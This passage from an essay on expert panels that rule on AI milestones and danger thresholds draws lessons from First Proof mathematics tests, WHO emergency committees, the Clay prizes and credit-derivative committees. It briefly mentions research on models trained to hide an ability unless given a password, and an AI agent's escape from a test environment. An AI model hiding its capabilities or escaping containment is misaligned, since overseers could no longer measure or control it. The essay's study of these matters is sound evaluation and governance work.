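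One correct proof is enough to show that a model can solve at least one important open problem, whoever ran the test. If the milestone is how reliably the model does so without help, the 4,000 and the missing prompts matter as much as the 372. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about most such announcements, "Successes are announced and failures are not."

Private logs can fill these gaps because they record failed attempts, prompts and human help. But the claimant decides what to log and may limit what the panel can publish, as Anthropic did with METR. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record a plan before testing that states the exact version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need. Evaluators would document and justify any later change, and their reports would separate the planned tests from anything they tried afterwards. Otherwise,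 a tester who tried twenty setups could report only the one that suited the claimant.

### First Proof

Tests written for the panel are the hardest for a claimant to prepare for, and the most expensive to make. The best example so far is First Proof, in which mathematicians test AI on problems they have solved but not published. In the first round, in February 2026, anyone could spend a week trying ten problems. Companies' internal systems did much better than their public models, according to Scientific American, but the organisers could not check whether people had helped the systems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which reported attempts by an internal model, acknowledged that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

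*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a second round that the organisers ran and graded entirely themselves. The ten problems used came from mathematicians' own research, and each had a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared in public. The contributors agreed not to discuss the problems with AI systems unless the provider kept no data, and not to work or consult for AI companies from March to September 2026. Each wrote a statement in advance about how novel and difficult the solution was. The organisers then tried the candidate problems on leading public models for up to 30 minutes each. They dropped two, one because a model reduced it to a known result and the other because a search found a paper that nearly settled it. None of the models solved any of the ten that remained.

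First Proof accepted only systems that used publicly available models. Each system had to attempt all ten problems within 24 hours and without human help, and its makers had to let First Proof publish its code, logs and answers. First Proof ran the systems on computers it rented. In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, Castelvecchi (2026) noted that the public-access rule excluded Aletheia, Google's mathematics system, and the unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The results therefore could not establish what the companies' best systems could do.

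The organisers recruited 30 referees from names that the problems' authors suggested, and two or three of them graded each solution. Each solution appeared under an animal name to hide which system had written it. Referees could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor revisions, ask for major revisions, or reject it, and the first two grades counted as a pass. A solution with an error qualified for minor revisions if the referee was so confident an expert could fix it that nobody would have to check the correction. That is a much stricter standard than a preponderance of the evidence. Bad writing or missing citations could not lower a correct solution's grade below minor revisions.

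The three university teams each built a harness around commercial models, while OpenAI supplied a single prompt for its own.

| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich, Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 submitted | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

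Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one system. The referees admired ProofCouncil's proof on a random differential equation, which used a new approach. On a geometry problem that no system solved, ChatGPT cited a nonexistent theorem that was essentially the one it had to prove. Several solutions to a problem by Richard Schwartz borrowed heavily from an earlier paper of his without crediting him. One referee, evidently Schwartz, called it "pretty shocking" that a solution did not cite his paper, but the solution still passed, which suggests that the grading rules kept his annoyance from affecting the verdict.

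The referees had other possible conflicts of interest. Donations from Anthropic and OpenAI helped to fund the grading, including modest research money for each referee but none for the editors who settled the verdicts. The animal names protected against favouring a donor, but not against bias for or against AI in general, since every solution came from an AI system. Johnson (2026) reported in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that the project began partly as an attempt to regain control of the story from technology companies, so the organisers had a stake too. A panel could reduce the risk of bias for or against AI by mixing in some solutions written by people.

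The third round, in October, had a similar design, with proofs of up to 12 pages and separate grades for correctness, exposition and attribution. First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. Astra on its own solved seven for $36. Every problem was solved by at least one system, but a harness built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, solved none.

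With only ten problems, a small difference between two scores can be luck. A system that solves half of such problems on average would get seven or more right about 17 percent of the time, so OpenAI's rise from five to seven is weak evidence of progress by itself. A system that solves 60 percent would get nine or more only about 5 percent of the time, so ProofCouncil's improvement is harder to explain by chance. However, the problems changed between rounds, and *FrontierMath Erdős* points out that First Proof's problems may no longer be hard enough for the best systems.

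The third round also penalised wrong answers, to encourage systems to submit nothing when unsure. Scores for correctness ran from −1 to 1, with zero for no answer. If a correct solution earned 1 and a wrong one −1, a system should submit only when it is more than 50 percent sure. This is the error-cost rule when both kinds of error are equally bad. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's harness, Siege, declined five problems and solved three of the other five.

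### When a failed test counts

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro got the random differential equation problem wrong in an attempt that cost $11. ProofCouncil, which used mainly the same model, cost $313 and produced a proof that all three referees rated essentially flawless. A panel that had tried only OpenAI's prompt might have concluded that the model could not solve the problem. ProofCouncil also used other companies' models, so its success cannot be attributed entirely to GPT-5.5 Pro, but the gap shows how much a negative finding depends on the tester's effort.

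How much testing effort is enough depends on the standard of proof. Suppose safeguards are required unless the probability that a model has a dangerous ability is below 20 percent, and a panel initially puts that probability at 50 percent. Its test never finds an ability that isn't there, and finds one that is there with probability s. If the test finds nothing, the probability that the model has the ability falls to (1 − s)/(2 − s). With s at 60 percent, that is about 29 percent, so the safeguards should still go ahead. The test has to catch the ability more than 75 percent of the time for a result of nothing found to bring the probability below 20 percent. If the panel starts at 80 percent, the test has to catch it about 94 percent of the time.

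A panel can estimate s by checking whether its testers find an ability known to be hidden in a model. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then measured how well various methods brought it out. A panel could include such a model among the real ones it gives its testers. The estimate would be rough, because an ability hidden on purpose may be easier or harder to find than one that nobody has looked for properly.

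Repeating the test helps if the model succeeds only occasionally. To be 95 percent sure of seeing at least one success from a model that succeeds one time in twenty, a tester needs 59 independent attempts. But 59 attempts with the same bad harness are far from independent. In the ARC-AGI-3 dispute, changing two settings nearly tripled a model's score, while more attempts with the old settings would probably have left it unchanged.

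The test budget should match what users would spend. For a danger threshold, those users include criminals and hostile governments, so $300 per problem would be too little. The same amount might be plenty for a contract about a product that has to be cheap to be useful.

A claimant's own failed tests are better evidence when it wanted to succeed. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to do well in First Proof and wrote the prompt itself, so ChatGPT's failures there are good evidence about what it could do with that prompt. A company hoping to stay below a danger threshold has no reason to look for a better prompt. In that case, the panel needs testers who want to find the dangerous ability, and the claimant should have to answer their technical questions.

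### A finding of insufficient evidence

Sometimes the panel cannot get enough evidence to decide. Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators conclude that the evidence is insufficient, as long as they can justify that conclusion, so that companies cannot pass by withholding information. Evaluators would report what passed, what failed and what they could not assess. If a company objected to a request for information, it would have to suggest an alternative, and a neutral arbitrator would decide.

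In June, errors in OpenAI's interface stopped ProofCouncil from submitting anything on one First Proof problem. The organisers left the entry blank but noted that the system would plausibly have solved the problem. In October they described ProofCouncil's nine correct answers as two more than last time, which makes sense only if they had since counted the blank as a pass.

The proposal works well against a claimant that wants a yes. A company that declares it has reached AGI and then withholds its test records gets no payment, so it has good reason to cooperate. But a company that wants a no can gain by withholding its records. Suppose the company thinks there is a 70 percent chance that its logs would prove its model has crossed a danger threshold. If a yes would cost it $100 million in delays and safeguards, opening the logs has an expected cost of $70 million. Withholding them is cheaper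 whenever a finding of insufficient evidence would cost the company less than that, and if the finding has no consequences, it has the same effect as a no.

The charter should therefore fix the consequence of a finding that evidence was withheld. For a danger threshold, withheld evidence should trigger the same safeguards as a yes until the company produces it. With a milder consequence, a company certain that its logs would prove a yes would still be tempted to withhold them. When a payment depends on the milestone, the default should usually be a no. But in a contract between two companies, the side that wants a no may hold some of the evidence. Microsoft, for example, might have had records of how customers used OpenAI's models through Azure, and a default of no would have rewarded it for withholding them. Missing evidence should count against whichever party caused the gap, as it does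 under the misconduct rule when a researcher refuses to hand over records.

Some gaps in the evidence are nobody's fault, such as when the right test doesn't exist yet or the company never had a reason to collect the data. If every such gap counted as a yes, companies would need safeguards for any danger that scientists can't yet measure. The panel should still give its best estimate with a range. A range of 10 to 40 percent contains the 20 percent bar, so the panel can call the evidence insufficient and name the test that would settle the question. Doing nothing is also a decision, so the users have to act on the best estimate until someone runs that test.

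A company's refusal to share its records is also evidence. If the records would clear the company, it would normally have a reason to show them, so a refusal should make the panel think it more likely that the company has crossed the threshold. A refusal should count for less if the records contain real trade secrets. The panel can test whether secrecy is the real reason by offering to send one person, bound to confidentiality, to read the records on the company's premises.

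## When to convene and when to rule

Inspecting records on a claimant's premises may make a ruling more accurate, but it takes time. While the panel deliberates, a company may hold back a harmless product or keep selling a dangerous one. A charter has to specify who can start a case, how long the panel may take, and when its ruling expires.

### Who can start a case

Only the Director-General can convene a WHO emergency committee, so the experts on the roster cannot call a meeting themselves. The Director-General depends on governments for news of outbreaks. Under the health regulations, a government must notify WHO within 24 hours if an event meets at least two of four criteria: it has a serious effect on public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it could well spread across borders, or other countries are likely to restrict travel or trade. According to *Global Public Health Security*,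 governments must also report a single case of smallpox, SARS and a few other diseases, whatever the circumstances. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) examines how reliably officials apply these criteria and concludes that more prescriptive criteria and better training could improve the results.

If the Director-General believes that an international emergency is under way, he must consult the affected country. If the country agrees with him, the amended regulations (text in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2024) require him to get the committee's views only on which measures to recommend. If he and the country still disagree after 48 hours, he must get the committee's views on whether there is an emergency.

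Until May 2026, no WHO Director-General had declared an international emergency before convening a committee. According to EMJ's *79th World Health Assembly*, the Democratic Republic of the Congo announced an outbreak of Ebola disease on 15 May, and Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an international emergency two days later. Laboratories had confirmed only eight cases in Congo, but eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, as had two travellers in Uganda's capital with no apparent link to each other. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) treated these results as signs of a much larger outbreak. No vaccine or treatment existed for Bundibugyo virus. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with Tedros. By 17 November, Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Tedros was right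 to act on eight cases, but one success doesn't show how often such quick decisions would be wrong.

Article 90 of the AI Act lets the EU's scientific panel send the Commission a "qualified alert" on its own initiative when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel can also send one if it suspects that a model meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", a category that brings extra duties for the model's maker. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission then decides whether to demand documents or evaluate the model.

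The AGI panel that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on could act only after OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. That rule would be useless for a danger threshold, because a company that hopes to be found below the threshold would never declare that it had crossed it. Someone without that interest, such as a regulator or the panel itself, has to be able to start the case.

If anyone can bring a case to a panel, a rival could file repeated complaints to delay a competitor's release. Sweden's misconduct board accepts reports from anyone and dismisses the weak ones. A milestone panel could require written reasons, as the AI Act does, and keep a short list of events that automatically open a case, much as a single case of smallpox automatically triggers a public health report. An AI agent's escape from a test environment, like the one OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, would be an obvious candidate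 for the list.

### From first warning to declaration

| Outbreak | First warning | Committee meetings up to the declaration | Emergency declared | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 6–7 August 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 October 2018; 12 April, 14 June and 17 July 2019 | 17 July 2019 | 350 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 22–23 and 30 January 2020 | 30 January 2020 | 30 |
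| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 15 May 2026 | None | 17 May 2026 | 2 |

The first warning here is the date WHO or the affected country announced the outbreak or, for COVID-19, the date WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia in Wuhan. The viruses had already been spreading for some time.

In West Africa, the delay came before the committee met. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières called the outbreak unprecedented at the end of March 2014 and out of control in June. Internal emails that the Associated Press later obtained showed that WHO officials had discussed an emergency declaration in early June and had worried that it would anger the affected countries and damage their economies. When the committee met in August, with about 1,700 reported cases and more than 900 deaths, its members unanimously agreed that the outbreak was an emergency, even without a full count of cases.

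*Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* also blames the criteria, which gave a country's need for outside help less weight than factors such as the current number of cases. The outbreak quickly overwhelmed the region's health services, but a criterion based on size is met only once an outbreak is large.

In eastern Congo, WHO convened the committee early enough, but the committee three times advised against declaring an international emergency. In October 2018 and April 2019 there were no cases outside the country, and in April the members also saw no added benefit in a declaration. In June a family carried Ebola into Uganda. The committee then accepted that the event was extraordinary and might spread internationally, but advised against a declaration because formal recommendations would not improve the response. Members also feared that neighbouring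 countries would close their borders. In July, after a case appeared in Goma, a city of well over a million people on the Rwandan border, the committee advised a declaration. By then there had been about 2,500 cases.

The COVID-19 committee had 15 members. *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (Jee, 2020), written by one of them, explains that one purpose of a declaration was to alert countries with weak public health systems so that they could prepare. On 22 January 2020 the members were divided, and Tedros asked them to continue the next day. They knew that the virus was passing between people in China, but they had little information on how severe the illness was and no clear evidence of sustained spread elsewhere. Several thought it was too early for a declaration when the only choice was yes or no. A week later there were cases in 18 other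 countries, some of them caught locally, and the committee advised a declaration.

In 2020 Lucia Mullen of Johns Hopkins University and four colleagues published an analysis of 66 committee statements on nine events. Under the legal definition, an event must be extraordinary, put other countries at risk through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. Mullen and her colleagues noted which of these criteria each statement relied on, and found that committees often interpreted them vaguely, applied them inconsistently, and failed to explain which ones an event had met.

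In February 2016 WHO declared an emergency over clusters of birth defects in Brazil before anyone had proved that the Zika virus was causing them. In June 2019 there was no doubt that Ebola was causing the outbreak in eastern Congo, and the virus had crossed a border, but WHO's emergency committee still advised against a declaration.

The definition does not include whether a declaration would help. The worry about closed borders was reasonable, and a Director-General ought to weigh it. But the committee treated whether there was an emergency and whether to announce one as a single question, so its "no" could mean either that there was no emergency or that announcing one would do harm. A milestone panel could make the same mistake if its members thought that a "yes" would hurt the claimant's share price or slow a useful product. The panel should rule only on whether the claimant has reached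 the milestone, and leave the effects of announcing it to whoever wrote the consequences into the charter.

Some critics think that declarations come too late even when the committee works well. Mpox had circulated in Africa for more than 50 years before WHO first declared it an emergency in 2022, without the agreement of its divided committee. A new variant and rising case numbers were apparent in 2023, but WHO did not make its second declaration until August 2024. *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A ‘Signal Of Failure’* (Cullinan, 2026) reports on the launch of a study of these delays by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. Els Torreele, who wrote the study, said that it was still important to call out an outbreak that had got out of control, but wasteful to do it so late. She and the panel's co-chair, Helen Clark, want the money spent earlier, on local health care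 and research. Their argument is more about budgets than committees, but it also applies to danger thresholds, because if a panel may act only after a model has crossed one, the safeguards will come when the model is already dangerous.

### The alert level that countries added, and the one they refused

The committee that met in January 2020 suggested that WHO consider an intermediate level of alert, so that experts who were worried but not yet convinced could advise something between yes and no. One draft of the renegotiated health regulations contained an "early action alert" for events short of an international emergency, as Devex's *Will new global health rules help make the world safer* describes, but governments dropped it.

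The level they did add, in force since September 2025, is above the old one. A "pandemic emergency" is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

- it has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so
- it is exceeding what their health systems can cope with, or is at high risk of doing so
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so
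- it requires rapid, equitable and better coordinated international action, involving the whole of government and society

The WHO Director-General decides whether to declare a pandemic emergency when he decides whether to declare an ordinary one. Because "high risk" is enough to meet the first three conditions, he can base the declaration on a forecast. Director-General Tedros, who called a pandemic emergency the "new and highest classification" (WHO, 2026), decided that the Ebola epidemic of May 2026 did not qualify. Eleven countries, including the United States, have rejected the amendments that created the category.

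A serious argument against the intermediate level was that it would not stop governments from ignoring WHO's advice. Devex's *Could a mid alert system work for health emergencies* attributes this view to a committee that reviewed the regulations. The response to COVID-19 supports it. Scoop's *The Amended International Health Regulations And INB* cites the Independent Panel's finding that many countries did essentially nothing after the declaration of 30 January, and acted only when WHO used the word "pandemic" on 11 March, 41 days later. If governments ignored WHO's highest alert, they would probably have ignored a lower one.

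The same evidence raises a concern about the level that governments chose. Now that a higher level exists, governments may treat the old declaration as an intermediate alert and wait for the higher one before they spend money. A milestone panel that reports in grades could have the same problem. Each grade needs its own consequence in the charter, such as a release limited to vetted customers, because a grade without one encourages everyone to wait for the next.

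### Slow panels

Climate scientists can take years to assess the evidence. The first main report of the IPCC's sixth assessment, in August 2021, covered papers that journals had accepted by the end of that January, and the synthesis of the whole assessment followed in March 2023. By then its evidence on the physical climate was more than two years old. This did little harm because the climate system doesn't change its behaviour in two years. The IPCC can also work faster on a narrow question. Governments asked for a report on 1.5°C of warming in December 2015 and received it in October 2018. But a report on AI published in December 2026 from papers two years old would miss ARC-AGI-3 and every version of GPT-6.

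The Clay Mathematics Institute deliberately takes its time in judging solutions to the seven mathematical problems for which it offered $1 million each in 2000. Under its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), solvers cannot submit their work directly to the institute. They must publish it in a refereed journal of worldwide repute, or in another outlet that the institute accepts, and then wait at least two years while other mathematicians examine it. The institute may appoint a committee only if it judges that the solution has won general acceptance. The committee has at least three members, two of them experts in the area, and reports within a "reasonable time". The institute gives no reasons for a refusal. It may reconsider if new information comes to light, but only after another two years.

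AI put these rules under strain in 2026. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours and checked it in Lean. Three days later, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said the problem had "apparently been settled" and described the institute's own process as "deliberately unhurried". On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) acknowledged that the institute's rules came from a time when computer checking was much less developed, but kept them.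 Neither proof can win a prize before the autumn of 2028, and OpenAI has said it won't claim the money.

The institute waits two years even when a computer has checked a proof line by line, because it also wants mathematicians to understand the result. A more practical reason to wait is to sort out credit. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had also been working on Navier–Stokes, partly with OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their sessions and got no answer. OpenAI first wrote that it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use had helped to improve its models. A day later, it wrote that his prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system. Buckmaster gave much of the credit for his own progress to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

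Even when OpenAI set its agents to work is unclear, since Smithsonian gives 1 September and Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives 28 August. Clay's rules tell the institute to pay special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, and let it include the people who had them in the award. Settling the credit could easily take two years. But a panel that has to release a payment or start a safeguard can rule immediately on whether the result is correct and decide the credit later.

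### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar of heavy water at room temperature. Such a process would have meant almost limitless cheap energy, and the state legislature voted $5 million for the research within weeks. In April the US Secretary of Energy asked an advisory board to assess the claim. The board's panel of about twenty scientists, led by the chemist John Huizenga and the physicist Norman Ramsey, visited laboratories and compared results.

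The panel published an interim report in July and a final one in November. Both concluded that the evidence for excess heat was not convincing and advised against a special research programme, though the final report favoured modest funding for careful experiments through the usual grants. The interim report gave Congress and the department a usable answer four months early. But after that, the members could change their view only by contradicting themselves in public, and we can't know whether that affected any of them.

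Ramsey insisted on a preamble to the final report, which cautioned that nobody could dispose of every claim because believers could always blame a failed experiment on some unknown fault. This let the panel rule on the evidence without closing the subject. In 2004, after researchers still working on cold fusion asked for another review, the department recruited 18 reviewers. Half read the papers at home, and the other half also attended a day of presentations. The reviewers split about evenly on whether the experiments showed excess heat, but most thought the case for nuclear reactions inconclusive, and the department described their conclusions as similar to those of 1989. Reopening the question took little effort and gave the claimants a hearing they could not call hasty.

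### Whether to wait another month

How long a panel should take depends on how much it would learn by waiting. Suppose the chance of a wrong ruling is 0.30 today, 0.15 after a month's work and 0.10 after two months. A wrong ruling does 100 units of harm, and each month of delay does 10.

| When the panel rules | Chance of error | Expected cost of error | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
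| Now | 0.30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| After one month | 0.15 | 15 | 10 | **25** |
| After two months | 0.10 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The panel should take one month, which costs 10 in delay and cuts the expected cost of error by 15. A second month would also cost 10 but would cut the expected cost of error by only 5. It would become worthwhile if delay cost less than 5 a month, or if a wrong ruling cost more than 200.

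Looking only one month ahead can mislead, though. Suppose the deciding test takes two months, so the chance of error is 0.30 now, 0.28 after one month and 0.05 after two. A panel that compared only today with next month would find totals of 30 and 38 and rule immediately, but waiting two months for the test would bring the total down to 25. So the panel should ask at the start when each important result is due and whether any possible result would change its ruling. If none would, there is no point in waiting.

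Interested parties will disagree about the costs. A company that loses 20 for every month it holds back a product would want an immediate ruling, because waiting a month would bring its total to 35. In an outbreak, the harm from delay also grows as cases multiply, which was the argument for acting on eight confirmed infections in May 2026. The charter should therefore set the figures, or at least a deadline, before anyone makes a claim.

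With AI, the model may also be out of date before the panel reports. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra after about ten weeks, so a panel that spent eleven weeks on the earlier model, as METR did on its assessment of Anthropic, would have ruled on one that OpenAI had already replaced. This may not matter when the ruling decides a payment, because a milestone stays reached. A ruling on a danger threshold has to account for later models. A finding that the model crossed the threshold could apply to every later model from the same company until the company shows that a particular one is less capable, while a finding that it did not should cover only the version tested.

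### Rulings that expire

A panel can often get the benefits of both a quick answer and a careful one by issuing a provisional ruling first. Suppose temporary safeguards during the review reduce the harm from delay from 10 to 4 a month. The total harm would then be 19 if the panel ruled after one month and 18 if it ruled after two, so the second month of review becomes worthwhile.

WHO already works this way. The Director-General's recommendations to governments expire automatically after three months. He can extend them for up to three months at a time, but they cannot outlast the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration. In the 2026 Ebola epidemic, he issued the first set on 22 May (WHO, *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). The committee met again on 18 August, and new recommendations followed on 24 August (WHO, *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*,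 2026). The first set would have lapsed two days before its replacement, unless WHO extended it. A two-day gap hardly matters for advice to health ministries, but it would matter if a company could switch off a safeguard as soon as a ruling expired.

The emergency itself lasts until the Director-General ends it. *Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC) has Declared Twice in 2014* describes the polio declaration in May 2014, after the virus had spread between countries. That emergency was still in force more than eleven years later. This may be justified, since polio has not gone away, but governments learn to ignore an emergency that never ends.

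A provisional ruling on an AI model needs an end date and a rule for what happens if the panel misses it. If temporary safeguards simply lapsed, a claimant could escape them by answering questions slowly. If they continued indefinitely, the panel would have little reason to finish. The charter could let them lapse if the panel caused the delay and continue if the claimant did. If a payment is in dispute, the company that would owe it could put the money in an account that neither side controls until the final ruling. At each renewal, the members should decide whether they would make the same ruling on current evidence, not just whether anything has changed since the last one.

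## Votes, dissent and who can overrule the panel

Panel members who have studied the same evidence may still disagree at the deadline, so the charter has to specify how many votes a yes requires, what outsiders are told about the disagreement, and who can overturn the ruling.

### How many votes make a yes

Some panels decide by simple majority, while others require a supermajority or unanimity. Panels that work by consensus usually don't vote. The chair declares agreement once nobody is still objecting, so one stubborn member can hold up a decision, and members can give in from fatigue with no record of their objection.

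Requiring more votes for a yes reduces the influence of members who had already decided to vote yes. In the earlier example of five members, two of whom always vote yes, a simple majority approves an unmet milestone about 66 percent of the time. If a yes takes four votes, at least two of the three honest members, who are each right 70 percent of the time, must also be wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or about 22 percent. But the panel then recognises a real milestone less often, 78 percent of the time instead of 97.

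| Votes needed for a yes | Wrong yes, if two members always vote yes | Correct yes, if two members always vote yes | Wrong yes, if two members always vote no | Correct yes, if two members always vote no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 100% | 100% | 22% | 78% |
| 3 of 5 | 66% | 97% | 3% | 34% |
| 4 of 5 | 22% | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 of 5 | 3% | 34% | 0% | 0% |

A company seeking a payment wants friends on the panel who will vote yes, so it makes sense to require four of the five votes for a yes. A company hoping to stay below a danger threshold wants friends who will vote no, and two of them could block every yes if four votes were required. Requiring only two votes for a yes gives the same protection in that case. Both rules lead to frequent errors if nobody is biased. Five honest members would approve a deserved payment only 53 percent of the time under the four-vote rule, and would raise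 a false alarm 47 percent of the time under the two-vote rule.

### Why unanimity can backfire

Requiring all five votes may not be the safest guard against a wrong yes. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed why in *Convicting the Innocent*, using a model of a jury. When a conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote matters only if all the others have voted to convict. A juror who doubts the defendant's guilt can therefore assume that the others saw signs of guilt and that their evidence outweighs hers, so she may vote to convict despite her doubts. If every doubter did so, the votes would carry no information, so in the model's equilibrium doubters vote to convict only some of the time.

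The same reasoning applies to a milestone panel. Suppose each of five members has private evidence that points the right way 70 percent of the time, yes and no are equally likely at the start, and both mistakes are equally bad. Let s be the probability that a member whose evidence points to no votes yes anyway. Each member then votes yes with probability 0.7 + 0.3s if the company has reached the milestone, and 0.3 + 0.7s if it hasn't. A doubter is indifferent between the two votes when four yes votes from the others exactly offset her own evidence:

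((0.7 + 0.3s) / (0.3 + 0.7s))⁴ = 0.7 / 0.3

This gives an s of about 0.58. Under unanimity, the panel wrongly says yes 18 percent of the time and correctly says yes 51 percent of the time. Under simple majority, with members who follow their own evidence, those figures would be 16 and 84 percent. With eleven members, the chance of a wrong yes rises to about 21 percent under unanimity but falls to 8 percent under simple majority. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* explains that the chance of convicting an innocent defendant under unanimity never falls to zero, however large the jury.

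Members who ignored this reasoning and voted only on their own evidence would rarely agree on a yes. The five members in the example above would miss a real milestone 83 percent of the time. In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen makes the same point about juries, which would almost always acquit the guilty if jurors voted this way.

Real people behave partly as the model predicts. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* tested groups of three and six people. Under unanimity, many voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence, but the groups convicted fewer innocent defendants than under majority rule. Members of a milestone panel can also show each other their evidence, so they have less need to guess what the others know. However, a member with a sound objection may drop it because four colleagues seem convinced. Asking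 each member to write down a provisional vote and reasons before the discussion would bring such objections out.

### A panel of interested parties

Most charters try to keep interested parties off the panel, but the panels that rule on credit default swaps openly include them. These contracts work like insurance, with the seller paying the buyer if a named company or government defaults or suffers another "credit event" listed in the contract. Until 2009, each buyer had to notify each seller of an event, and a seller who disagreed that one had occurred could refuse to pay. Many firms had bought protection from one party and sold it to another, so one refusal could disrupt a whole chain of contracts. Since then, a single ruling by one of five regional Determinations Committees has applied to everyone who uses the standard contract.

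The committees that rule on credit default swaps are made up of firms that trade them. ISDA (2012), the derivatives industry's trade association, described the original design as ten dealers and five non-dealers, such as investment funds. At least 12 of the 15 members, or 80 percent, had to agree on whether a credit event had occurred. Dealers qualify mainly by trading volume, so the seats go to those with the most business in these contracts. The work is unpaid, and firms have been leaving. DC Administration Services' *DC Secretary Announces Annual Determinations Committees Outcome* (2026) lists seven global dealers, including Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, and three non-dealers, Citadel, Elliott and Pimco. Mizuho holds an eighth dealer seat in four of the regions.

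If neither answer gets 80 percent of the votes, the question goes to three independent outsiders. This had happened four times by April 2024, when the law firm Linklaters finished ISDA's *Report on the Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024), a review for the industry. Over the previous five years, the committees had faced 142 questions and answered about 57 percent of them within 30 days.

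One of the harder cases was Novo Banco, the "good bank" that Portugal created from the failed Banco Espírito Santo. On 29 December 2015 the Bank of Portugal moved five senior bonds from Novo Banco back to the failed bank, which left bondholders with a far worse debtor. Buyers of protection on Novo Banco argued that this was a credit event called governmental intervention. The European committee received the question on 30 December and voted on 12 January (Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees, 2016). Eleven firms voted no and four voted yes, which left the no side one vote short of the twelve it needed.

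The committee had no list of outside reviewers for its region and had to ask for nominations. Barristers argued both sides at a hearing on 12 February, and the committee later published the video. Three days after the hearing, Beltrami, Hapgood and Rix (2016), in *Novo Banco External Review*, unanimously chose no as the better answer to whether the central bank's transfer of bonds counted under the contract. The contract covered "a mandatory cancellation, conversion or exchange" of a bond and any event with an analogous effect. The yes side argued that the central bank could have got the same result through an exchange. The reviewers replied that the drafters had used the word "transfer" in the preceding clause but not in this one, and that a broad reading of the catch-all phrase would make the rest of the definition redundant.

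The outside review protects the market against a captured committee, because a group with just over 20 percent of the votes can send a case to the reviewers even if the other members object. It would be hard to use against a sound committee, because the reviewers had to be unanimous to reverse a position that had won more than 60 percent of the vote, according to the law firm Orrick. In the Novo Banco case, the review added 34 days of uncertainty. An AI panel could copy this rule, but the reviewers' task was manageable because the contract already had a detailed definition. Reviewers deciding whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI would have had no such text to interpret.

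### Traders voting on their own contracts

The standing complaint about the committees is that members might "vote their book", or favour whichever answer pays them. There is some evidence against this. Pimco was one of the largest sellers of protection against a Russian default, but IFR's *Shrinking CDS committee sparks questions over US$9trn market's future* reports that it was among the 12 firms that voted in 2022 to trigger the payout. One vote doesn't prove much, since outsiders could not see Pimco's full position and a vote the other way would have attracted attention. Members also sometimes abstain. According to IFR, Credit Suisse did so when the committee ruled on the bank's own contracts in 2023.

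Since 2016, members have had to give formal assurances about how they manage conflicts of interest, and firms now send lawyers to the meetings. Those Linklaters consulted broadly thought the committees reached the right results, though nine of the firms consulted were members. Linklaters still considered conflicts of interest the greatest risk to the system, because traders who distrust the committee members may stop trading. Most of the regulators consulted named conflicts as their main concern. Adding more investment funds to balance the banks would not help much, since funds are more likely than dealers to have bet heavily on one answer.

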